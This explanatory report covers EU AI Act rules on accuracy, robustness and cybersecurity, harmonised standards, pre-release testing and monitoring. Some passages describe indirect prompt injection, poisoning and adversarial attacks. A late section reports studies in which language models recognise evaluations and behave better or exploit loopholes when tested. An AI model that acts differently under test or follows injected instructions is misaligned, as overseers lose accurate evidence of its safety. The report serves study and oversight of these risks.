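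Paragraph 3 requires the provider's instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider picks the metric, and a poor choice can hide serious failures. If 5 of every 100 patients arriving at the hospital are emergencies, a triage tool that classes nobody as an emergency classifies 95 percent of patients correctly but is useless. A buyer would learn more from the share of real emergencies that the tool catches. Article 13, on instructions for use, also requires the provider to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system.

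Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it. For example, a sensor may slip off a patient's finger and send a blood oxygen reading of zero, or two wards may record temperature in different units. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups or fail-safe plans.

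The same paragraph requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, the triage tool might keep learning in use and wrongly rank some patients with chest pain as low priority. They wait for hours, so their records show no urgent treatment, and the tool learns from those records that such patients are not urgent. It is less clear whether the rule covers a provider that freezes the tool and trains a new version each year on the same hospital's records, although this could produce the same loop more slowly.

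Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. A system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against five AI-specific problems:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake
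- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from the system
- flaws in the model itself

The reference to unauthorised third parties may not cover a nurse with legitimate access who enters false readings to move a friend up the queue, though the hospital would surely want protection against this too.

### What the words mean to an engineer

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for two things. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural robustness, which concerns naturally occurring changes such as noise or a new patient population, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation of the input. The AI Act uses the word more narrowly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's "robustness" to non-adversarial robustness and places adversarial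 robustness under "cybersecurity". The paper concludes that both legal terms require resilience against disruptions to performance.

This affects which evidence a provider can use. RobustBench, a benchmark that compares models' resistance to adversarial attack, is relevant to paragraph 5 despite its name. A good score does not show that the triage tool will work with new bedside monitors. For that, the provider would need a test closer to WILDS, which measures performance on data that differ from the training data. Cybersecurity is also broader than adversarial robustness, since it includes protecting the model against theft.

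Nolte, Rateike and Finck also find three expressions in paragraph 1 ambiguous. One is "consistently", which could mean that the triage tool performs as well in its fifth year as in its first, performs equally well in every hospital, or always gives the same answer to the same data. Each meaning requires a different test, and a tool could pass one and fail the others.

The EU AI Act does not define "lifecycle", and its articles on record-keeping and post-market monitoring use "lifetime" instead. The OECD defines the lifecycle as running from planning to retirement. If a hospital keeps using a tool for five years after the vendor stops supporting it, the Act leaves unclear whether the vendor is still responsible for the tool's performance.

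"Appropriate level" is the most consequential of the three. Article 8 gives some guidance, since it requires providers to take account of a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. But Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter than "appropriate". A provider that chose not to halve a small risk because of the great expense might meet the "appropriate" standard but not the "as resilient as possible" one. Nolte and her co-authors interpret the law and the technical literature, and a court could read the words differently.

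Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both recruitment software and power grids. Tamponi and colleagues argue that what robustness means depends on the use, the data and the type of model, so a provider has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. Resistance to adversarial attack is crucial for a self-driving car, for example, but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. This is a good reason to keep numerical requirements out of the Act itself, but someone still has to set them.

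### The unfinished standards

The EU uses harmonised standards to set the technical requirements. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must show compliance another way.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Their members are national standards organisations, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. If a standard could not cover every use, it should at least set out a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

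The committee has also received conflicting advice on how specific its standards should be. In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how standards could define compliance with the high-risk requirements in practice. It wanted a small number of standards that covered all sectors but were "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

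CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, they would publish drafts without a formal vote if the public enquiry result was positive, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

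The committee has finished one of the requested standards, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The standard deals with how a provider organises its work. A company could have excellent procedures for approving a design and still not know how much accuracy its triage tool may lose when the monitors change.

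The standards closest to Article 15 are further behind. A draft that covered accuracy and robustness together closed for comment on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025). The committee has since split the subjects. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate accuracy draft that is not specific to any sector. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, two days after most high-risk duties would have begun under the Act's original timetable. That date may exaggerate the delay, since the committee can reuse material from the combined draft.

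Cybersecurity has its own draft standard, prEN 18282. Its scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, largely repeats the list of attacks in paragraph 5, but adds that the standard will provide objective criteria for decisions. As of July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, also listed standards under development on risk management, bias, data quality and the evaluation of computer vision systems. By then the committee had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

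The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act, and that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers of these models to a code of practice instead, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

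The process also gives private bodies considerable influence over what the law requires. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of standards as meaningful, but urged more transparency. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright also restricts access to the standards, so researchers often work from other definitions of robustness.

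They propose adding standards for particular sectors beneath the general ones, with a public repository where providers can share test methods. This would suit the subject better than one general text, but it would give more work to a committee that has not finished its first set of standards. An easier remedy may be the one reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed firmer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready. It hopes to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, which would still be slow for AI.

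Engineers can consult ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part describes three kinds of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on disturbed data. Formal methods prove mathematically that certain disturbances cannot change the output, which is stronger evidence but rests on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. A draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods in more depth. The series does not cover other kinds of AI or specify what drop in performance is acceptable for a hospital vendor's product, for example.

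### The British code and the ETSI standard

Work on security has moved faster outside the AI Act. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice with 13 principles. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has members well beyond the EU, turned this work into a technical specification three months later. Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, traces the specification to the public consultation on the British code. ETSI issued the current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025.

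The two texts follow the same five phases and call for much the same things in each:

| Phase | What the code and the ETSI standard call for | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training on AI threats, a threat assessment, security as a design goal, human responsibility | The vendor works out how an intruder could reorder the queue |
| Development | An inventory of assets, secure infrastructure and suppliers, documentation, testing | The vendor checks that nobody has altered a pre-trained component |
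| Deployment | Clear information for users about data use, limits and safe operation | The hospital learns which monitors the vendor has tested |
| Maintenance | Security updates, fresh tests after major changes, logs and monitoring | The vendor tests a retrained model as if it were new |
| End of life | Secure disposal or transfer of data and models | The hospital deletes patient data and old model files |

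The code and the ETSI standard differ mainly in status and form. The code is one government's advice, while national standards organisations voted on the ETSI standard, so a buyer in Spain or Poland can more easily write the standard into a contract. ETSI also broke the principles into smaller provisions that a company can track separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 in the 2025 specification. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

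Both texts give engineers much more detail than Article 15 does about what to do and when. For example, Article 15 has no separate rule on disposing of a model. The standard addresses threats such as indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system later reads. Article 15 does not name this attack, although its general duty to resist manipulation would cover it.

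Neither the code nor the ETSI standard, EN 304 223, sets a minimum level of performance for a model under attack. Both also leave out most of what the AI Act calls robustness, because they cover security threats and not changes such as the introduction of new monitors. Meeting EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act. A provider could still use it to organise its security work now and check the result against the draft standard prEN 18282 later.

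### An audit of three general frameworks

Many organisations use broader AI frameworks as security guides, though these were written for other purposes. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an audit of three of them: the AI and data protection toolkit from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire; and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

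Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded each recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. Four industry experts reviewed a selection weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a finding was kept only if at least three of them supported it.

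The audit found 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The largest group, with 60 concerns, involved processes that the documents did not define well enough to carry out securely. For example, NIST's text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit calls for "appropriate" technical measures against bias. Article 15 would probably have attracted similar objections. The experts did not accept every concern. The researchers had classed the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer as unenforceable, but the experts pointed out that an organisation can document the consultation.

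The headline percentages deserve less confidence. The study defines the "compliance-security gap" as the share of concerns that are high-risk or extremely high-risk, and reports gaps of 69 percent for NIST, 75 percent for ALTAI and 80 percent for the ICO. The risk levels in its detailed results give about 63, 61 and 63 percent, so the three frameworks would have nearly equal gaps. Different cut-offs may explain the discrepancy, but the study's discussion also gives NIST's figure as 56 percent, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

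Even if the 69 percent figure is correct, it describes only how serious the discovered flaws are, not the share of all risks that a framework leaves open. The researchers did not compare breaches at organisations that follow the frameworks with breaches elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they may have missed concerns and that the ratings are subjective. The audit is most useful as a list of phrases that an engineer cannot implement without making further decisions.

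### A specification for a chest X-ray classifier

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that show how many such decisions there are. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American ones. Although both were neural networks that read medical images, a buyer could learn nothing about the results of one test from the results of the other.

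Suppose a company sells a tuberculosis classifier that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list. Its specification might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | The provider's specification | What Article 15 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | On familiar scanners, the classifier flags 92% of tuberculosis cases and clears 85% of healthy patients | Declared accuracy levels and metrics, of the provider's choice |
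| Permitted loss across scanners | On each of three unfamiliar scanner models, it flags at least 89% and clears at least 80% | Resilience "as possible"; no limit or sample size |
| Named attacks | FGSM, PGD and Square Attack, with no pixel changed by more than 2 of 256 grey levels; each attack reverses at most 10% of correct results | Measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate"; no list of attacks or pass mark |
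| Poisoning | The provider verifies the origin of every training file and pre-trained component; a second radiologist rechecks 5% of labels | Measures against data and model poisoning "where appropriate" |
| Fallback | No score for an untested scanner, a poor image or a delay over 60 seconds; the X-ray goes to a radiologist, marked "not analysed" | Technical and organisational measures; a backup or fail-safe plan is optional |

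Both studies measured AUROC, which can hide the failure that the scanner rule should catch. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a new scanner lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same and so does the AUROC. But the classifier flags only patients above a fixed score, so it misses more of the sick ones. The specification therefore counts the cases that the classifier flags.

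It also sets a limit for each scanner. If the classifier caught 93, 92 and 83 percent of cases on three scanners, the average would be just above 89 percent, but nearly all the drop in detection would affect patients at the third hospital.

The provider needs enough images to tell a real drop in detection from chance. If it tests 100 X-rays from tuberculosis patients and the classifier flags 92, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 87 percent. With 400 such X-rays and the same detection rate, the margin shrinks to about 2.7 points, just small enough to support the 89 percent limit. At a clinic where one X-ray in a hundred shows tuberculosis, finding those 400 would mean collecting about 40,000 images from each scanner model, which Article 15 does not require.

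The three attacks represent different kinds of attacker. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, uses knowledge of the model's internals to change all the pixels in one step. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and is usually stronger. Square Attack needs only the classifier's outputs, and alters random square patches until the result changes. A provider could reasonably argue that none of these is the main threat at a hospital, because an intruder who can alter X-rays could often alter the radiologist's report too. The provider might then spend the money on protecting images in transit, which Article 15 would allow under the words "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

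Protection can also reduce accuracy. Engineers often harden a classifier by training it on images altered to fool it, which may make it slightly worse on ordinary ones. If the share of tuberculosis cases it detects fell from 92 to 90 percent, it would miss two more of every hundred patients with the disease, even if no attack ever came. The Act requires appropriate levels of both accuracy and cybersecurity and leaves the provider to decide how to balance them.

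The fallback rule matters most when the classifier does not detect that it cannot read an X-ray reliably. A missing score must never look like a negative result, so the X-ray is marked "not analysed". The rule also assumes that a radiologist is available. If the classifier stops working at night when none is on duty, the hospital needs on-call cover, which the provider's software cannot supply.

A competitor could allow performance to fall by ten percentage points, test its product on only one unfamiliar scanner, use FGSM as the only adversarial attack, and still describe the product as appropriately robust. Without a finished standard, an authority that disagreed would have to base its case on the risk to patients and the state of the art.

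## Testing systems before release

Once a provider has a specification like the one for the X-ray classifier, someone has to test the product against it. The OECD leaves the testing arrangements to governments, and the EU, Australia and Canada have each decided some of them for certain systems. None of the three sets a general maximum failure rate, so the organisation that builds or buys a system usually chooses its own pass mark.

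| Rules | Subject of the tests | Timing | Tester | Pass mark | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance for the intended purpose; compliance with the Act | During development and before sale | Provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and products | Thresholds that the provider sets in advance | The outside body, if there is one; authorities on request |
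| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities and tendencies | During development and before release | Provider, normally with independent evaluators | Risk tiers that the provider defines | AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Australia, Statement 28 | Speed, response to faults, reliability; resistance to attack as a recommendation | Test phase | Government agency | None | Not specified |
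| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Bias in data; likely impact of the decisions | Before launch | Federal department, with outside reviewers for higher-impact systems | No figure | The public |

### What the tests have to cover

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to test it before release, and earlier in development as appropriate. The tests should help the provider choose measures against the risks it has identified. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity.

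The provider has to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For the triage tool, a threshold might be that it misses at most 2 percent of emergencies. The Act gives no figure, but setting one in advance at least prevents a provider from deciding what is good enough after seeing the results.

Australia's rules for its own agencies are more specific about the kinds of test. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* has three criteria that agencies "must" meet and one that they "should" meet. The examples below involve a hypothetical agency that uses AI to sort benefit claims.

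| Criterion | Force | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Must | Response times, delays and use of resources under various loads | Engineers simulate the surge of claims after a flood |
| 102 | Must | Negative testing, failure testing and fault injection, including incorrect or harmful inputs | They enter a birth date in the future and cut the database connection halfway through a claim |
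| 103 | Must | Reliability over an extended period, in edge cases and extreme conditions | They run the software for weeks on the strangest claims in the archive |
| 104 | Should | Adversarial testing, or red teaming, of security and privacy measures | Hired attackers try to extract other claimants' data |

An agency could therefore complete every mandatory test without anyone trying to break into the system. There is some reason for criterion 104's weaker wording, since it covers poisoned training data and planted backdoors, which an agency that buys a finished model can rarely test for properly. But it also covers attacks that an agency can test for, those on a trained model, such as inputs designed to fool it. It would make sense to require at least these tests for any system that the public can access.

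General-purpose models need different tests, because nobody can list everything people will use them for. The legal duty is in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to do this. The code is voluntary, according to the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, in an introduction also reproduced by the institute. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but still has to comply with Article 55.

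According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories evaluate what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They use benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much better people perform a task with the model's help. They also run lighter evaluations at set points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computation. Testing only the finished model would be too late if someone could steal it earlier or if staff were already using it.

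A model may score poorly on a dangerous task only because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. The code therefore requires strong efforts to do so, known as "elicitation". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples such as giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. The effort should match what a likely misuser could manage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported some results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five about 67 percent of the time.

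### Self-assessment and outside bodies

Before a system is sold, a conformity assessment establishes that it meets the legal requirements. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the Act's *Article 43* requires the provider to carry out the assessment itself. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. None of these steps requires a new test, so a provider could complete all three even if its earlier tests were poor, as long as they were well documented.

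Stricter rules apply to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess them themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. If the standards are still missing when the duties begin in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment. Recruitment software would get no added scrutiny, because its providers assess it themselves whether or not a standard exists.

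Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can inspect the training and test data and require more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse a certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system.

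The provider chooses and pays the notified body. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and accepting the most lenient decision. It could still choose the body reputed to be the most lenient.

How the triage tool must be assessed depends on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does not, it would need only self-assessment as emergency triage software. If it does, and medical-device law requires an outside assessment, as it does for all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body will check the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The Act has always let existing product assessors do this work if they meet certain conditions of independence and competence. In July 2026 the European Union set a deadline of 28 January 2028 for them to apply for designation under the Act.

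A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in its original documentation are exempt. Without this exemption, a tool that updates itself every night might need a new assessment after each update. However, a broad description could allow a system to become very different from the assessed version.

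Canada requires more review when the stakes are higher. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launch, a department must test its data for unintended bias and complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
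|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Software may decide | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse | As for Level II | A human decides | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A human decides | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

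Canada's scale is finer than the EU's, which only separates high-risk systems from all others. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, and if it earns at least 80 percent of the available points for mitigation, its impact score is reduced by 15 percent. A Level III system with a score of 58 percent would then fall below 50 percent and become Level II, so no human would have to make the final decision. Reviewers can recommend changes but cannot veto a launch. The directive also does not bind provinces, which run most of Canada's health care, so it would usually not cover a hospital's triage tool.

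For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice normally requires independent external evaluators as well as the company's own team. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions: the model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or the company could not find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. In practice, external evaluators have often had much less access. A tester who sees only the public version may be measuring the strength of its filters instead of what the model can do.

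### How many clean tests are enough

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Under the Code of Practice, a company defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. In both cases the company judging the risk also wants to sell the product, so outsiders need a way to check whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

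Suppose the provider of the triage tool says that it misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, and offers as proof a series of tests with no misses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 clean tests, or about 4,700 tests if the tool fails once. All of these cases must be emergencies, because the claim is about missed emergencies. If 5 percent of arriving patients are emergencies, the provider needs records from about 60,000 arrivals to get 3,000 emergencies.

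The provider must also report every round of testing. A tool that misses 1 emergency in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a miss. If the provider runs ten such rounds on fresh cases, the chance that at least one round has no misses rises to about 40 percent, and a regulator who sees only that round will be misled. Even a good tool that misses only 1 emergency in 10,000 would, by chance, fail at least one of 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time.

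The tests have to be independent. A provider could turn 300 patients' records into 3,000 test cases by making ten slightly different versions of each. But if the tool tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the evidence is worth little more than 300 tests, and the upper bound on its error rate is close to 1 in 100.

The bound is also invalid when the tests do not resemble use. Suppose the tool never fails on adults but misses 10 percent of emergencies in children, and the provider tested it only on adults. It could pass 3,000 tests, or 3 million, and still miss 2 percent of all emergencies in a hospital where children make up a fifth of them, 20 times the rate the provider claimed to have ruled out.

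A failure rate estimated from random tests doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because random tests measure how common dangerous inputs are, while an attacker searches for one that works. If one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards, 3,000 random prompts have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. An attacker with an automated program can try a million prompts, find the weakness and use it every time. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for such weaknesses, provides better evidence, but it reveals only what those testers found with the time and access they had.

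### Who can stop a release

Canada is the most open about results. Its departments publish their impact assessments and, where the directive requires outside review, at least a plain-language summary of that review. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, providers must keep their test records for the authorities but don't have to publish them. Signatories to the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and evaluations before release, and publish a summary where doing so helps reduce risk. The code doesn't require them to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

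The AI Office can also test a general-purpose model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to judge compliance when the information a company has supplied is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. This is an investigative power, so the Office does not routinely test new models.

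*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission's testers much better access than most outside evaluators get. The Commission can ask a company for source code, model weights and the same access the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging so the company can't learn what the testers asked. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

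A bad test result can keep a model off the EU market, but not automatically. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A model could do alarmingly well on a test of hacking skills without its provider having broken any rule, so the Commission would have to connect the result to a specific failure, such as inadequate risk reduction.

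Most government testing institutes cannot block a model's release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel access or forbid a release. It tests models that surpass the previous state of the art, and its priorities include misuse. AISI also tests after significant changes to a system, such as a new web search tool, or after outsiders find new ways to get more out of a model. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also relied on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024. A Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, but Congress has not passed it.

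Voluntary testing can still improve a product. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The fixes cost little, so OpenAI had good reason to make them. There has not yet been a public case in which an institute advised a company to delay a major release and the company stood to lose a great deal of money by agreeing.

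The institutes also need to agree on methods if one government is to rely on another's results. Their international network, NAAIMES (2026), has published a best-practice document on automated evaluations, mainly of capabilities. These evaluations include multiple-choice tests and open-ended tasks, which evaluators often mark using a written guide. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they only measure performance on set tasks. A hospital could not learn from a system's high score on a medical test whether its nurses will follow a bad recommendation.

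Chris Canal, whose evaluation company EquiStamp has worked with the EU and British governments, told Axios that testing should start from a specific threat, such as biological weapons, and measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. This approach makes the results easier to use in decisions, but it could miss threats nobody thought of. He also said British officials had left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

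### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. The European Union now requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. Member states may share one. The AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises, with priority for small and mid-sized companies.

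A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. When the testing ends, it receives a report that it can use in its conformity assessment. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. Sandboxes are most useful for small companies with unusual products, which might otherwise discover a legal problem only after paying to build the whole system. Sandboxes can't replace general testing duties, because companies choose whether to apply and regulators can supervise only a few projects at a time.

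The EU also allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The 2026 amendments extended this option to products such as medical devices, and member states may set up similar schemes for vehicles and aircraft. A hospital could record the triage tool's rankings without showing them to the nurses, and later compare them with what happened to the patients.

Such a trial would be much closer to real use than a test on old records, but it might be too short. Article 60 normally limits these trials to six months, with one possible six-month extension. A hospital with 200 arrivals a day would see about 36,000 patients in six months. If 5 percent of them were emergencies, the trial would include 1,800 emergencies. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1 in 600. The hospital would need the extension, or a partner hospital, to reach 1 in 1,000. Article 60 also requires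 informed consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a simple X-ray classifier, a general-purpose language model can often distinguish a test from real use, because test scenarios tend to be tidier than real requests or contain invented companies and easy opportunities to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it detects these clues, the results will overstate how safely it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

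In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline reached 0.92. Both people and models were better at spotting tests when the AI was acting as an agent with tools. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results probably understate how well models can now recognize tests.

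There is also some evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its researchers suppressed internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. The Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise deception by models during evaluation, but nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm that they have succeeded.

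Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site in July, argues that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, either because scores are inflated or because test conditions differ from real ones. It presents Tiedrich's own views, not OECD policy. The steps include balancing standardised tests with customised ones, testing throughout the lifecycle and adapting evaluations to the different organisations involved, according to *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a notice from Analysis Group, a consultancy that works with Tiedrich.

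For the triage tool, this could mean a common test that lets hospitals compare products, followed by a local test using each hospital's own monitors and patients. The vendor would need detailed results to fix its model, while the hospital mainly needs to know when nurses should not rely on the tool. Customised tests would probably have caught the failure with children in the example above. They would be less effective for models that recognise when they are being tested, unless evaluators can make the tests look like ordinary work.

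## Monitoring systems in use and stopping them when needed

A test before release shows how a hospital's triage tool performed with the patients, monitors and nurses of that time. A year later, the hospital may have replaced the monitors, and the nurses may have stopped questioning the tool's rankings. Under Principle 1.4, systems should be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" and, where appropriate, there should be some means to override, repair or decommission them. To put this into effect, a law has to require someone to monitor the system and someone to act when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act has detailed duties of both kinds, although for most high-risk systems they begin only in December 2027 or August 2028.

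### From the log to the recall

Monitoring starts with logs. Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced with its 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the Act lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for a triage tool, so the provider could log each ranking without the blood oxygen reading behind it. If new blood oxygen monitors then caused a run of bad rankings, nobody could trace the problem to them.

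The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. If a patient's family complains after a year, the provider may still have the technical documentation but no record of what the tool did in the patient's case.

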